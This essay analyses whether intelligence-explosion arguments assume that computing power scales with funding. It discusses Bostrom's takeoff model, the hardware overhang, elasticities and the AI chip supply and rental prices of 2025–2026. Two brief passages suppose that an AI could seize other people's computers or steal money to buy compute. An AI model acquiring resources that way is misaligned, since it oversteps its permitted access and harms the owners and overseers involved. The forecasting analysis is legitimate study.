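# Does the intelligence-explosion argument assume that computing power scales linearly with funding? Parallelisation limits and takeoff speed

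## What is an intelligence explosion, and where does computing power enter the argument?

An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI improves AI, and each improvement speeds up the next. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

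Money was part of the argument from the start. A guest on British television had remarked that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since people can make human brains more easily by having children. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intellect would not be worth the money, but thought it fairly probable that an ultraintelligent one could be built for twice the cost. He did not base this guess on any calculation. Good also expected the machine to be "ultraparallel", with a vast number of parts working at once, because the brain works that way far more than any computer of the 1960s did.

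Whether an intelligence explosion happens depends largely on how much each generation of machines improves on the last. Suppose a gain of 10 points in intelligence lets a machine design a successor that is only 5 points better, which then manages 2.5, and so on. The gains never add up to more than 20 points. If each gain is at least as large as the last, intelligence keeps rising. The philosopher David Chalmers calls this assumption the proportionality thesis. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, illustrates the threshold with a nuclear pile, where the reaction dies out if each neutron leads to fewer than one new neutron on average. In the first pile, in Chicago in 1942, the figure was 1.0006, and output doubled every two minutes. Enrico Fermi, who built it, could calculate beforehand when the pile would pass 1. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody understands intelligence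 well enough to make the same calculation for AI.

### Bostrom's equation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its best-known modern form in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom's question is how long the takeoff would last, meaning the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A slow takeoff would take decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. Bostrom thinks a slow takeoff is the least likely, though not impossible. The reasoning rests on a schematic equation:

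rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the quality-weighted effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed for each unit of gain in intelligence.

Suppose a system has an intelligence of 100 units and a recalcitrance of 10, meaning that ten units of effort raise its intelligence by one unit. If a human team puts in a steady 100 units of effort a month, the system gains 10 points every month and reaches 340 after two years. Now suppose the system does the work itself, with effort equal to its own intelligence. It gains 10 points in the first month, 11 in the second, when it puts in 110 units of effort, and 12.1 in the third. It grows by a tenth each month, doubles about every seven months, and reaches roughly 985 after two years. Changing only who does the work has made the growth exponential.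 Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point at which the system's own effort starts to outweigh everyone else's.

But this result depends on the convenient assumption that recalcitrance is constant. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, lets recalcitrance rise in proportion to intelligence. In the example above, it would be 10 when intelligence is 100, 11 at 110 and 20 at 200. The system then gains 10 points a month for ever, so there is no explosion. Bostrom does allow that recalcitrance may rise as the easy improvements run out, although Benthall writes that Bostrom never mentions this possibility. Bostrom himself expects recalcitrance to be low around human level and thinks it may even fall there. In one of the illustrations in Bostrom's book, recalcitrance falls as fast as intelligence rises. A system that used to double every 18 months then needs only 7.5 months for its first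 doubling after the crossover, and it grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, covers all these cases with one formula, in which the rate of growth is proportional to intelligence raised to some power. A power of 0 gives linear growth and a power of 1 gives exponential growth. With any power above 1, intelligence reaches infinity in finite time, so the formula must break down before then. The paper's main point is that real improvement comes in rounds, and some rounds, such as designing and training a new model, take months. If rounds have a minimum length, growth can still outpace any exponential, but it can't reach infinity in finite time.

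All of this treats intelligence as a single number. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018) objects that human cognitive ability consists of many different skills, so there may be no single quantity to put into the equation. Even when people agree on what to measure, the choice of scale matters. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, but exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. The equation is best read as a way of keeping track of the argument.

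### What can improve, and in what sense

Bostrom lists three things about a human-level AI that someone could improve. The first is its algorithms, the methods by which it learns and reasons, though he admits that the difficulty of improving them is hard to predict. The second is its content, meaning what it knows. An AI that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old but at machine speed could get through the Library of Congress in a few weeks.

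The third is hardware, where recalcitrance looks lowest because the project needs more computers rather than new discoveries. Bostrom writes that in the short term, computing power should grow roughly in line with funding. There may also be a hardware overhang, which is computing power that already exists when the right software arrives and lets that software scale up at once.

A comment on *Superintelligence 6*, part of a 2014 online reading group on the book, casts doubt on the second and third of these. If extra hardware is cheap and helps, the developers would presumably have used it already on the way to human level, and the same goes for reading the internet. The objection about content has held up well, since today's language models are trained on much of the public web well before anyone would call them human-level. A hardware overhang is still possible, but there would have to be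 some reason why the project had been running on so little hardware.

Hardware could make an AI more intelligent in more than one sense. Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. At ten thousand times human speed it could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon.
- A collective superintelligence is a large number of smaller minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing system. Bostrom imagines a planet like Earth with a million times the population, and so with hundreds of thousands of living Einsteins.
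- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, in the way that humans are smarter than elephants or chimpanzees.

Speed helps most when a task is a long series of steps that must be done in order, while numbers help most when people can divide the task up and work on the parts separately. *Superintelligence 5*, from the same reading group, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. Someone who thinks and types ten times faster finds it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching side by side find it only a bit sooner than one person would.

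### Four uses for extra chips

"More computing power" can therefore mean several things, and people in the debate often conflate them. Suppose a lab has 1,000 chips, runs each copy of its AI on ten of them, and then buys another 1,000.

It could run more copies, say 200 instead of 100. The copies don't have to wait for each other, so doubling the chips almost automatically doubles the number of copies. Whether 200 copies get twice as much done as 100 depends on the work.

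It could instead try to run each copy faster by spreading it over twenty chips. Any part of the program that cannot be split takes as long as it did before, which limits the speed-up (Amdahl's law). Bostrom states explicitly that extra processors raise speed only to the degree that the program can run in parallel.

The lab could instead train a larger model. This is the obvious way to get a smarter system, rather than a faster one or more copies, though Bostrom calls the link between computing power and quality "less straightforward". Training is one enormous job split across all the chips, so they have to keep exchanging results.

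The last option is to run more experiments. AI researchers find better algorithms largely by trying them out, and each trial uses chips. This use raises intelligence only indirectly, by helping human or artificial researchers make discoveries. Twice as many chips can run twice as many trials side by side, but this doesn't shorten any of the trials, and researchers often need the result of one before they know which to run next. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) identifies a shortage of chips for experiments as one of two major obstacles to a software-only intelligence explosion, one driven by better algorithms while the stock of chips stays fixed. The other obstacle is the need to train each new generation of AI.

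Much of the disagreement over hardware comes from people having different uses in mind. Evidence that a typical program gains little from a second processor bears on how fast one copy of an AI can run, but not on how many copies can run. Similarly, the ease of copying software doesn't show that any single copy will think faster or that the next training run will finish sooner.

### From money to capability

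For funding to produce an intelligence explosion, it has to pass through a chain of steps:

money → chips → useful arithmetic → trained models or running copies → research → capability

Money can buy more chips if there are chips for sale. Chips sit idle some of the time while they wait for data or for each other, so only part of their theoretical capacity goes into useful work. That work is training AI models or running copies of them. The models do research, partly by running experiments on the same chips, and the research makes the next AI more capable. This creates a feedback loop, because a more capable AI is better at research.

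*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a common way of modelling the loop, in which the amount of AI labour equals computing power multiplied by the efficiency with which the software uses it. In this model, an algorithm that needs half the arithmetic for the same work adds as much AI labour as doubling the chips, and it costs nothing to copy. A software-only explosion is therefore conceivable, and a poor return on funding would not be enough to rule one out.

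Economists measure the return on an input such as funding with an elasticity, the percentage rise in output for each one per cent rise in the input. An elasticity of 1 means proportional scaling, so doubling the input doubles the output. With an elasticity of 0.5, doubling the input gives only about 1.4 times the output (2 to the power 0.5), and doubling the output takes four times the input.

Elasticities multiply along a chain, so small losses at each step compound into a large one. Suppose, for illustration, that one per cent more money brings 0.9 per cent more chips, one per cent more chips brings 0.8 per cent more useful arithmetic, and one per cent more arithmetic brings 0.7 per cent more research. The elasticity of research with respect to money is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.5, so twice the money buys about 1.4 times the research, and ten times the money buys only a little over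 three times. An elasticity can also change as the input grows. If the chips run out, the first elasticity falls to zero, and so does the product, however well the later steps scale.

The effect on takeoff depends on whether the funding is a one-off or continues. The system in the earlier example grows by a tenth each month, so it doubles its intelligence about every seven months. If a single purchase of hardware doubled its intelligence overnight, it would reach every later milestone about seven months early. If the purchase multiplied its intelligence by only 1.4, the gain would be less than four months. In both cases, the system would then continue to grow by a tenth each month. To raise that growth rate, computing power would have to keep increasing, or the extra research would have to find ways to make further improvement easier.

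## Does the argument assume that twice the money buys twice the computing power?

Yes, but only in the short term and only for the number of copies of an AI that a project can run. The claim comes from two pages of *Superintelligence* where Bostrom asks how hard it would be to improve a human-level AI by giving it better hardware. In the short term, he writes, "twice the funding buys twice the number of computers", and twice as many computers can run twice as many copies of the software at once.

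The argument here has two proportional steps, from money to computers and from computers to copies. Bostrom doesn't claim that twice as many copies are twice as intelligent or make discoveries twice as fast. In a footnote, he says only that a larger population of copies should do better on work that is easy to divide, and that a project would have to coordinate the copies to get the full benefit.

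### How long the proportional rule lasts

A project can add computing power very quickly by renting computers through a cloud service instead of waiting for a delivery. It may still prefer to own its machines for secrecy. Bostrom also mentions that an AI might get computing power without paying, by taking over other people's computers.

The rule weakens as digital minds use a larger share of the world's computers, because buyers then bid up the price. In a competitive market, the cost of running one more copy should rise until it roughly equals what that copy earns. If only one project has the software, it might pay less because it has no rivals bidding for the same machines.

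Over a longer period, supply catches up with demand. High prices encourage chipmakers to produce more in their existing factories and to build new ones, which normally takes several years. Engineers can also design chips for this one kind of program, which Bostrom thinks might bring a one-off gain of ten to a hundred times. He cites a climate-modelling study in which custom processors cut costs by a factor of 24 to 34. AI companies already have much of this gain, because they train their models on chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks. The technology also improves. In the version of Moore's law Bostrom uses, computing power per dollar doubles about every 18 months, though he doesn't count on this continuing until human-level AI arrives.

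He concludes that a project could easily increase its computing power by several factors of ten once its system had reached human level, depending on how little hardware it had used before. The amount of hardware it starts with matters more than the proportional rule. In his example, a project could scale up a program that runs on a PC by a factor of thousands for a million dollars. A program that needs a supercomputer would cost far more to scale up.

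A critic can accept that twice the money buys twice the computers and still deny that anyone could scale up a human-level AI a thousandfold. Whether that is possible depends partly on how much the first system's hardware costs. If it runs on $1,000 of hardware, a thousand times as much costs $1 million, which a small company can find. If it runs on $1 billion of hardware, a thousand times as much costs $1 trillion, and chipmakers could not fill such an order at short notice.

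Bostrom concedes this a few pages later, writing that the first human-level AI may come from a large project with "pricey supercomputers" and that Moore's law may have run out by then. This is one of his reasons for not ruling out a slow takeoff. AI development has since moved toward large projects, with companies training their most capable models on some of the largest computing clusters ever built.

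### Running more copies does not require parallel software

James Fodor's *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* (2018) makes two objections to the idea that a project could quickly improve an AI by adding hardware. One concerns parallelisation, which means breaking a program into parts that many processors can work on at once. Many algorithms gain little from extra computing power unless someone finds an efficient way to parallelise them, and nobody knows whether a superintelligence's key algorithms would allow this. Even if they did, Fodor argues, writing good parallel versions would take a long time. The AI could help, but only as far as its original, limited hardware allowed. He therefore expects gradual progress, in which each improvement to the parallel program lets the project use more hardware, which then helps it improve the program a little further.

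Fodor has a point about the speed of a single copy. But it doesn't affect the claim about copies, since a project can install a second copy on a second computer without rewriting anything.

Bostrom had allowed for this point. He expects whole brain emulations (computer simulations of particular human brains) to gain speed from extra processors because the brain is highly parallel. He adds that important subroutines in many AI programs could benefit too. In an earlier footnote, he says that a single emulation spread over a massively parallel machine might think very fast but would still be one mind, not a collective.

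Still, Bostrom goes on to say that recalcitrance is likely to be low for speed as well as for numbers, and that the only difficulty is getting more computing power. The claim about numbers follows from his argument, but the claim about speed doesn't, because he gives no evidence of how far AI programs can be split across processors. A project could avoid this problem by moving its AI to faster processors, but only until it is using the fastest ones on sale, however much money it has.

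### Is there still a hardware overhang?

Fodor's other objection is that for a hardware overhang to exist, researchers would have to "leave money on the table". A team with a promising system would use as much hardware as it could get. It would be unlikely to spend years developing the system on primitive machines and then suddenly scale it up when the work was almost finished. And if the system already runs on about as much hardware as anyone could provide, a shortage of hardware will also slow down testing and tuning.

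The two objections are hard to make against the same project. The parallelisation argument assumes that the AI starts on little hardware and can't easily move to more, while the overhang argument assumes that it already uses nearly all the hardware anyone could give it. But a team can run one system on that much hardware only if it has already made the software parallel. Fodor could correctly answer that a program may run well on 10,000 chips and badly on 100,000, but the team would still have done much of the slow rewriting before takeoff began.

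Katja Grace, who ran the reading group on Bostrom's book, agrees that developers have probably used up any overhang by the time they reach human level. In the comments on *Superintelligence 6* she adds that an overhang is a one-off event anyway. She says hardware may keep improving quickly, but this would help every software project and gives no reason to expect anything special from AI. She concludes that the case for a fast takeoff has to rest on a huge increase in optimisation power.

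One-off gains can still be large. A thousandfold increase in hardware is about ten doublings, so a project whose computing power would otherwise have doubled every year gets ten years of growth at once. Such a gain depends on whether any overhang is left, and another comment on *Superintelligence 6* suggests two ways there could be. The right algorithm might not work at all until it suddenly does, so nobody would have a reason to give it much hardware beforehand. The commenter admits that the sudden jump would then need explaining. Or a human-level AI might earn or steal the money for more computers, which would make a big difference to a handful of people in a basement but not to a government project already spending all it can.

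Bostrom notes that researchers shelved neural networks for a while because they needed too much computing power, and took them up again when fast graphics processors made them cheap to run. This supports Fodor and Grace, because it suggests that developers of neural networks will use spare hardware as soon as they can.

#### Chips left over from training

A stronger reply to Fodor and Grace concerns the chips that the project already has. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy, so when training ends, the project can use the same chips to run many copies. In *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky estimates that the computing power used to create the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over a thousand times the number of people who work at Intel or Google. The estimate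 relies on a framework in which training is much more expensive than running, just as Microsoft spent a lot to develop Windows but each user runs it for very little.

A rough calculation shows where such numbers come from. Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. As a rule of thumb, training a model on a token takes about three times as much computation as producing one. The computation needed to train a model on 15 trillion tokens would therefore let it write about 45 trillion. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner assumes that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, or 53 million a year without sleep. At that rate, the same computation could run about 850,000 copies at human speed for a year. The real number could be much lower, because chips often use less of their capacity when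 generating text than when training, and because an AI may need more tokens than a person to think something through.

In 2024, Aschenbrenner made a larger estimate, predicting that companies would have tens of millions of AI chips by 2027, enough to do the work of perhaps 100 million human researchers. But experiments need chips too, so he thinks a millionfold increase in research effort might make progress only ten times faster.

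Fodor's own reasoning implies a bigger overhang of this kind. A team that uses more hardware to reach human level can add less by buying more, but it can run more copies when training ends. But a company that rents its chips has to keep paying for them, so it would need about twice its training budget to train the model and then run copies on the same scale. The copies are also a sudden addition to the workforce only if earlier models were of little use. A company that already runs a million copies of last year's model would get a million better workers, a much smaller change than going from a few hundred human researchers to a million artificial ones.

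An overhang can also build up again after a company has used it. Aschenbrenner points out that Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash did about as well on reasoning tests as OpenAI's original GPT-4 and was about ten times faster, though GPT-4 was only a year or so older. If a company finds a way to run its AI with a tenth of the arithmetic, it can run ten times as many copies on the chips it has, just as if it had bought ten times as many chips.

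This is why people disagree about whether faster AI progress makes a sudden takeoff more or less likely. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that the overhang is plausibly small now compared with what it will be later. It could grow if computing technology advances suddenly or a lot of new capital becomes available. A moratorium on large training runs would also enlarge it, because companies could keep accumulating chips they weren't allowed to use for training. *Superintelligence 27*, from the same reading group on Bostrom's book, similarly concludes that the faster hardware improves, the larger the overhang will be when machine intelligence arrives, and the faster the explosion.

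Some people who worried about AI used to argue for developing it as quickly as possible, so that the smartest AIs would always need most of the world's computing power and no single breakthrough could release thousands of them at once. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls this policy suicidal because researchers are too far from knowing how to align such systems.

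### What happens if money buys less than proportionally

The return on money matters much more if funding keeps growing than if a project makes a single purchase. Bostrom expects funding to grow before the crossover, while people still do most of the work. As the system starts to look promising, its owners may hire more researchers and buy more computing power, especially if its success surprises the world.

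A simple model shows what is at stake. Suppose that funding is proportional to the AI's capability, because investors pay for what it can do. Suppose also that capability grows at a rate proportional to the computing power that the funding buys. If ε is the elasticity of computing power with respect to funding, then

rate of change in capability = k × capability^ε

where k is a constant. If ε is 1, so that twice the money buys twice the computing power, capability grows exponentially. If ε is 0.7, a capability that starts at 1 follows the formula

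capability = (1 + 0.3kt)^(1/0.3)

where t is time. After a while this grows as about the 3.3rd power of time, which is slower than any exponential. The table gives the results when k is set so that capability doubles every year in the proportional case.

| Years | Capability if ε = 1 | Capability if ε = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 11 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 42 |
| 20 | about 1 million | about 240 |

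The difference is too small to notice in the first year, but after ten years the proportional case is ahead by a factor of 24. With an elasticity of 0.7, the first doubling takes 13 months, while a doubling that begins after ten years takes nearly three and a half years. A modest shortfall in the computing power that money buys therefore turns steady exponential growth into growth whose percentage rate keeps falling.

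But this result also depends on how strongly funding responds to capability. Suppose funding rises as the 1.5th power of capability, so that an AI twice as capable attracts 2.8 times the money. The exponent in the equation is then 1.5 × 0.7, or 1.05, so growth is faster than exponential even though spending still has diminishing returns. Funding could well rise this steeply while AI takes up a small share of the world's investment, since a slightly better system may be able to do many more jobs. It can't do so indefinitely, because AI would eventually take up all the investment there is.

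The assumption that more computing power brings proportionally faster progress may also be wrong. Some evidence comes from research funding for renewable energy, which Grace examined for *Superintelligence 6*. This funding rose steeply in rich countries in the early 1980s after an oil crisis, but she found surprisingly little relationship between it and various measures of progress, some of which followed almost straight lines. She chose the example before seeing the figures, so she didn't pick it to fit her view. But it is only one example, and any effect might have been spread over many years.

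AI Impacts' *Effect of marginal hardware on artificial general intelligence* (2017) says that nobody knows how hardware affects the performance of a general AI. The answer also depends on how performance is measured. Suppose that each doubling of hardware adds 20 points of IQ. Measured in IQ, the returns diminish quickly, since every further 20 points takes twice as much added hardware as the last. But if an AI 20 points above the smartest human could solve problems that thousands of scientists had failed to solve, the return in discoveries would be enormous.

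AI Impacts also considers what would follow if twice the hardware gave more than twice the performance. By the time a human-level AI cost as much as a human worker, a project could spend two workers' wages on a single larger system and get more than two workers' worth of output. The return on money could then exceed 1 even if chip prices rose somewhat with demand.

### Spending in later takeoff models

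Most later forecasters don't simply assume that twice the money buys twice the computing power. Tom Davidson's 2023 model of takeoff speeds comes closest to the funding loop above. In it, spending on training runs grows as hardware and software improve. Once AI can do about 6% of cognitive labour, investors "wake up" to its economic value and spending accelerates, which leads to more automation and then to more spending. GATE, a model that the research group Epoch AI published in 2025, includes adjustment costs, so investors who expand very quickly get less for their money.

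*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, instead projects the supply of chips directly. It forecasts that the world's computing power for AI will grow about tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027. The later AI Futures Model, from the same team, also takes the growth of computing power as an input instead of deriving it from what AI earns. Such a forecast can be wrong about how many chips the industry will make, but it doesn't depend on money buying chips at a fixed rate.

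A software-only intelligence explosion would not need extra money. In Yudkowsky's terms, the AI's "cognitive reinvestment" would go into better algorithms rather than more or faster computers. Forethought compares how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of human researchers has grown, and finds that the software has probably improved faster. In Forethought's model, this is enough for such an explosion. The first AIs able to do all of AI development might then produce dramatically more advanced systems within months. Money would still matter beforehand, since it determines how many chips the AIs have when the explosion begins.

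### Is recalcitrance really low?

Even if twice the money buys twice the computing power, the extra computing power may not easily make AI more intelligent. Benthall showed that growth stays linear if recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence, and he also gives a reason to expect such a rise. He considers four ways an AI could get better at prediction, which he regards as an essential part of intelligence. Its calculations can become more accurate only until they are exact, and faster only up to the limit of its hardware. It can't improve its starting assumptions without evidence, and to get better data it has to interact with the outside world. Benthall concludes that an AI would mainly need faster hardware and better data, and that an explosion is very unlikely if these become harder to get as the AI grows more intelligent.

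If that is right, an AI depends on buying hardware even more than Bostrom thought, because it can't get far by improving its own algorithms. But the limits Benthall identifies only matter for an AI that is close to them. A program that runs a thousand times slower than its hardware allows still has a lot of room to improve, and Benthall doesn't show how close the first human-level AI would be to those limits.

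In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) accepts that projects will run AI on more and better hardware, but doubts that this will lead to an intelligence explosion. He notes that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many. If intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would now be 33 million times more intelligent than in 1972, which Thorstad expects many readers to find implausible. He also cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly.

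This is a good reason not to assume that twice the computing power makes a single system twice as intelligent. But whether progress looks linear or exponential depends partly on the units, as with the Elo scale in chess. The history of transistors doesn't count against a hardware overhang either. Most of those transistors ran software that had no general intelligence to scale up, and an overhang is a situation in which hardware is ahead of software.

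Thorstad has a stronger case against Bostrom's most dramatic illustration, in which an AI becomes a thousand times more capable in just under 18 months. The illustration assumes that capacity was already doubling every 18 months with roughly constant effort, which Bostrom says is roughly in line with Moore's law combined with advances in software. But the effort was not constant. According to the economists Thorstad cites, chipmakers needed 18 times as much research effort to keep Moore's law going in 2014 as in 1971. Bostrom admits in a footnote that the inputs rose and suggests that progress in software may make up the difference, but he gives no figures. Without them, the thousandfold rise illustrates what falling recalcitrance would do but isn't evidence that recalcitrance will fall.

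The economists' figure can also support the opposite conclusion. In *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023*, the researcher Carl Shulman points out that the computing power a dollar could buy rose about a millionfold over the same period. That is 20 doublings, while the 18-fold increase in research effort is only a little over four. If AIs had been doing the research, and each doubling of computing power had doubled the work they could do, the supply of researchers would have grown far faster than the need for them, and diminishing returns in chip research would not have stopped progress from accelerating. But Shulman's comparison covers four decades, in which the industry had time to build factories for each new generation of chips, and a project in the middle of a takeoff would need its chips within months.

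## Does doubling spending double the number of chips a project can use?

Doubling spending doubles the number of chips for a small buyer, who can rent twice as many at the going price. A very large buyer gets less than twice as many, because its extra demand raises the price. If all buyers double their spending while the number of chips stays the same, the price doubles and nobody gets any more. The elasticity therefore depends on whether the project is a few people in a basement, a leading AI company or the whole industry.

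Suppose a company spends $1 billion on 20,000 chips at $50,000 each. If it doubles its budget and the extra demand raises the price by 25%, to $62,500, the $2 billion buys 32,000 chips, or 1.6 times as many. The elasticity is about 0.68, since 2 to the power 0.68 is 1.6. The second billion adds only 12,000 chips, at about $83,000 each, because the company pays the higher price for all its chips, not just the extra ones. At the same elasticity, ten times the money would buy 4.8 times the chips. A thousandfold increase, like the one Bostrom imagines for a program that starts on a PC, would take about 27,000 times the money.

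How far the price rises depends on the buyer's share of the market. Suppose chipmakers can't produce more this year, so a buyer can get more chips only if others take fewer. Suppose also that these other buyers cut their purchases by about 0.3% for each 1% rise in price. This assumed figure is low because companies that make a lot of money from AI will be reluctant to give up chips. The table shows what happens when one buyer doubles its spending.

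| Buyer's share of the supply at the start | Rise in price | Chips it gets, compared with before | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.99 times | about 1 |
| 10% | 25% | 1.6 times | 0.68 |
| 30% | 55% | 1.3 times | 0.37 |
| 100% (all buyers together) | 100% | no more | 0 |

The leading AI companies are somewhere in the middle of this table. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. A company of this size can grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share of the supply. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025, and that the world's stock about tripled in 2025. But a company that starts with a tenth of the supply can grow at most tenfold this way, however much it pays.

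### How quickly can supply respond?

In practice, higher prices bring out more chips if sellers have enough time. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of supply, which is the percentage rise in the quantity sold for each 1% rise in price. Call it η. A 1% rise in price brings η% more chips, so total spending rises by about (1 + η)%. For the industry as a whole, then,

elasticity of chips with respect to spending = η / (1 + η)

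If η is 0, all the extra money goes into higher prices. If η is 1, doubling the industry's spending gives it 1.4 times as many chips, and if η is 3, it gives 1.7 times as many. For the whole industry to get 1.6 times as many chips, as in the example above, η would have to be about 2.

#### Within days: renting

Over a few days, a project can only add chips that cloud companies have already installed and nobody is using. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, a report by a semiconductor research firm, explains that companies renting out chips on demand usually set a fixed price and rarely change it. As long as some machines are idle, a small customer who pays twice as much gets twice as many chips. Once none are idle, the customer can't get more at the posted price.

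This happened in early 2026, when on-demand chips of every type sold out and customers who had them refused to give them up. SemiAnalysis struggled to rent even 64 of Nvidia's older H100 or H200 chips, and half the providers it asked had none left. Buyers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Even a small buyer can count on doubling its chips by doubling its spending only when the market has spare capacity.

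Larger buyers sign contracts, and AI companies typically rent for four or five years, in blocks of 50 or 100 megawatts (roughly 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips). Tunguz, an investor who writes about the technology business, reports that the cloud company CoreWeave raised its prices by 20% and its minimum contract from one year to three. A project that wants to double its computing power for a six-month takeoff might then have to pay for three years of chip time, six times what it needs, though it could sublet the chips afterwards, as some renters have done. Bostrom's suggestion that a project could expand quickly through the cloud works best for projects that are small or that signed contracts before they needed the chips.

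#### Within a year: packaging and memory

Over about a year, the industry can make more chips in its existing factories, but the slowest step in production limits how many. One factory makes the processor on a silicon wafer, and another plant then joins it to stacks of very fast high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a step called advanced packaging. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, uses a version called CoWoS. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies packaging and HBM, rather than the processors themselves, as the bottlenecks in 2025.

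In 2025 TSMC could still move production from other products to AI. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 essay on the growth of computing power, estimated that AI was using only 5–10% of TSMC's most advanced production. But this source of growth runs out as AI's share rises. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that by September 2026 TSMC was short of packaging and of capacity on its two most advanced manufacturing processes. It was reallocating the available capacity among its customers, and most of it went to Nvidia and Apple.

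TSMC can still increase output somewhat at its existing plants, for example by converting older equipment to a newer process. According to t.media, its chief executive, C. C. Wei, said demand for CoWoS was growing by about 80% a year and the company was racing to triple its capacity.

Memory became scarce too. SemiAnalysis expected contract prices for two common types of memory to be about four and five times as high in early 2026 as a year before. Server makers then raised their prices by more than the cost of their parts had risen, and some data-centre operators delayed or abandoned their plans. The higher price of memory meant fewer finished machines, even though higher prices normally encourage supply. The shortage may last, since Akash Network, a cloud computing vendor, cites a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that server memory prices will keep rising through the second half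 of 2027.

#### Over several years: factories, power and buildings

SemiWiki reports Wei as saying that a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full production. A factory ordered today would therefore take three to five years to reach full production. TSMC had started some of its new factories earlier, and TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* dates volume production to the first half of 2027 at a new plant in Taiwan, the second half of 2027 at one in Arizona, and 2028 at one in Japan. It still forecasts tight supply for about three years.

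TSMC plans to invest $52–56 billion in 2026, up from about $41 billion in 2025. That is an increase of about a third, while the largest buyers of AI chips plan to raise their capital spending by more than three quarters. Over five years or more, η could still be high, because TSMC and its suppliers can keep building factories as long as they expect to sell the output.

Chips also need a building and a power supply. The largest AI data centre known to Epoch AI, built by Amazon for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity. It cost around $35 billion and has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, or about $50,000 per H100 equivalent. If the building isn't ready, buying more chips adds no usable computing power. In October 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described the possibility of having "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that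 I can't plug in" (quoted by Tunguz).

These limits haven't stopped sites from growing quickly. Epoch AI finds that the most computing power in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. It went from the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in September 2024 to 300,000 in June 2025. But companies planned these sites long before they could use the chips there. A project that reached human level unexpectedly could use sites that were nearly ready, but it could not plan and build a new one within a fast or even a fairly moderate takeoff.

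### What happened to prices in 2025 and 2026?

The H100 is useful for following prices because it has been on sale since 2022 and hasn't changed. SemiAnalysis found that the hourly rent on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, although rent normally falls as better chips arrive and most people in the industry expected it to. After that rise, a project with a fixed budget could rent 28% fewer chips. In October 2026, transactions averaged $2.74 and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). These figures come from different surveys, so they don't form a single series with the earlier ones, but all are well above the 2025 low.

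A project that doubled its rental budget between October and March would have ended up with only 1.45 times as many H100s, mostly because other people's demand raised rents. The project would have faced that increase even if it hadn't spent more, so the elasticity of 0.53 implied by these figures doesn't measure the effect of its own spending. At March prices, a small project that found chips to rent would still have got twice as many for twice the money.

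Chipmakers' profits show less of a squeeze than rents do. Gross margin is the share of a company's revenue left after the cost of making its products. Nvidia, whose chips provide most of the world's AI computing power, reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter that ended in October 2026, up from 73.4% a year earlier. Its revenue doubled over the same period, to $115.8 billion. If its costs per chip stayed the same, the higher margin would imply a price rise of only about 6%. In that case, most of the extra revenue must have come from selling more or better hardware.

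Prices can rise even if Nvidia's margin stays the same. If the parts of a system cost $10,000 and Nvidia sells it for $40,000, the margin is 75%. If the parts go up to $12,000, Nvidia has to charge $48,000 to keep that margin, so a $2,000 rise in costs adds $8,000 to the price. Something like this may be happening with memory. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing for the financial year that ends in January 2028. Akash Network cites news reports of increases of 15–17% on systems due to ship in early 2027.

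TSMC's margin rose more quickly, by 2.8 percentage points in one quarter, to 62.3% at the end of 2025. TSMC attributes the rise to lower costs, a favourable exchange rate and busier factories (*Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). Busier factories indicate strong demand, but they also leave less spare capacity for the next buyer.

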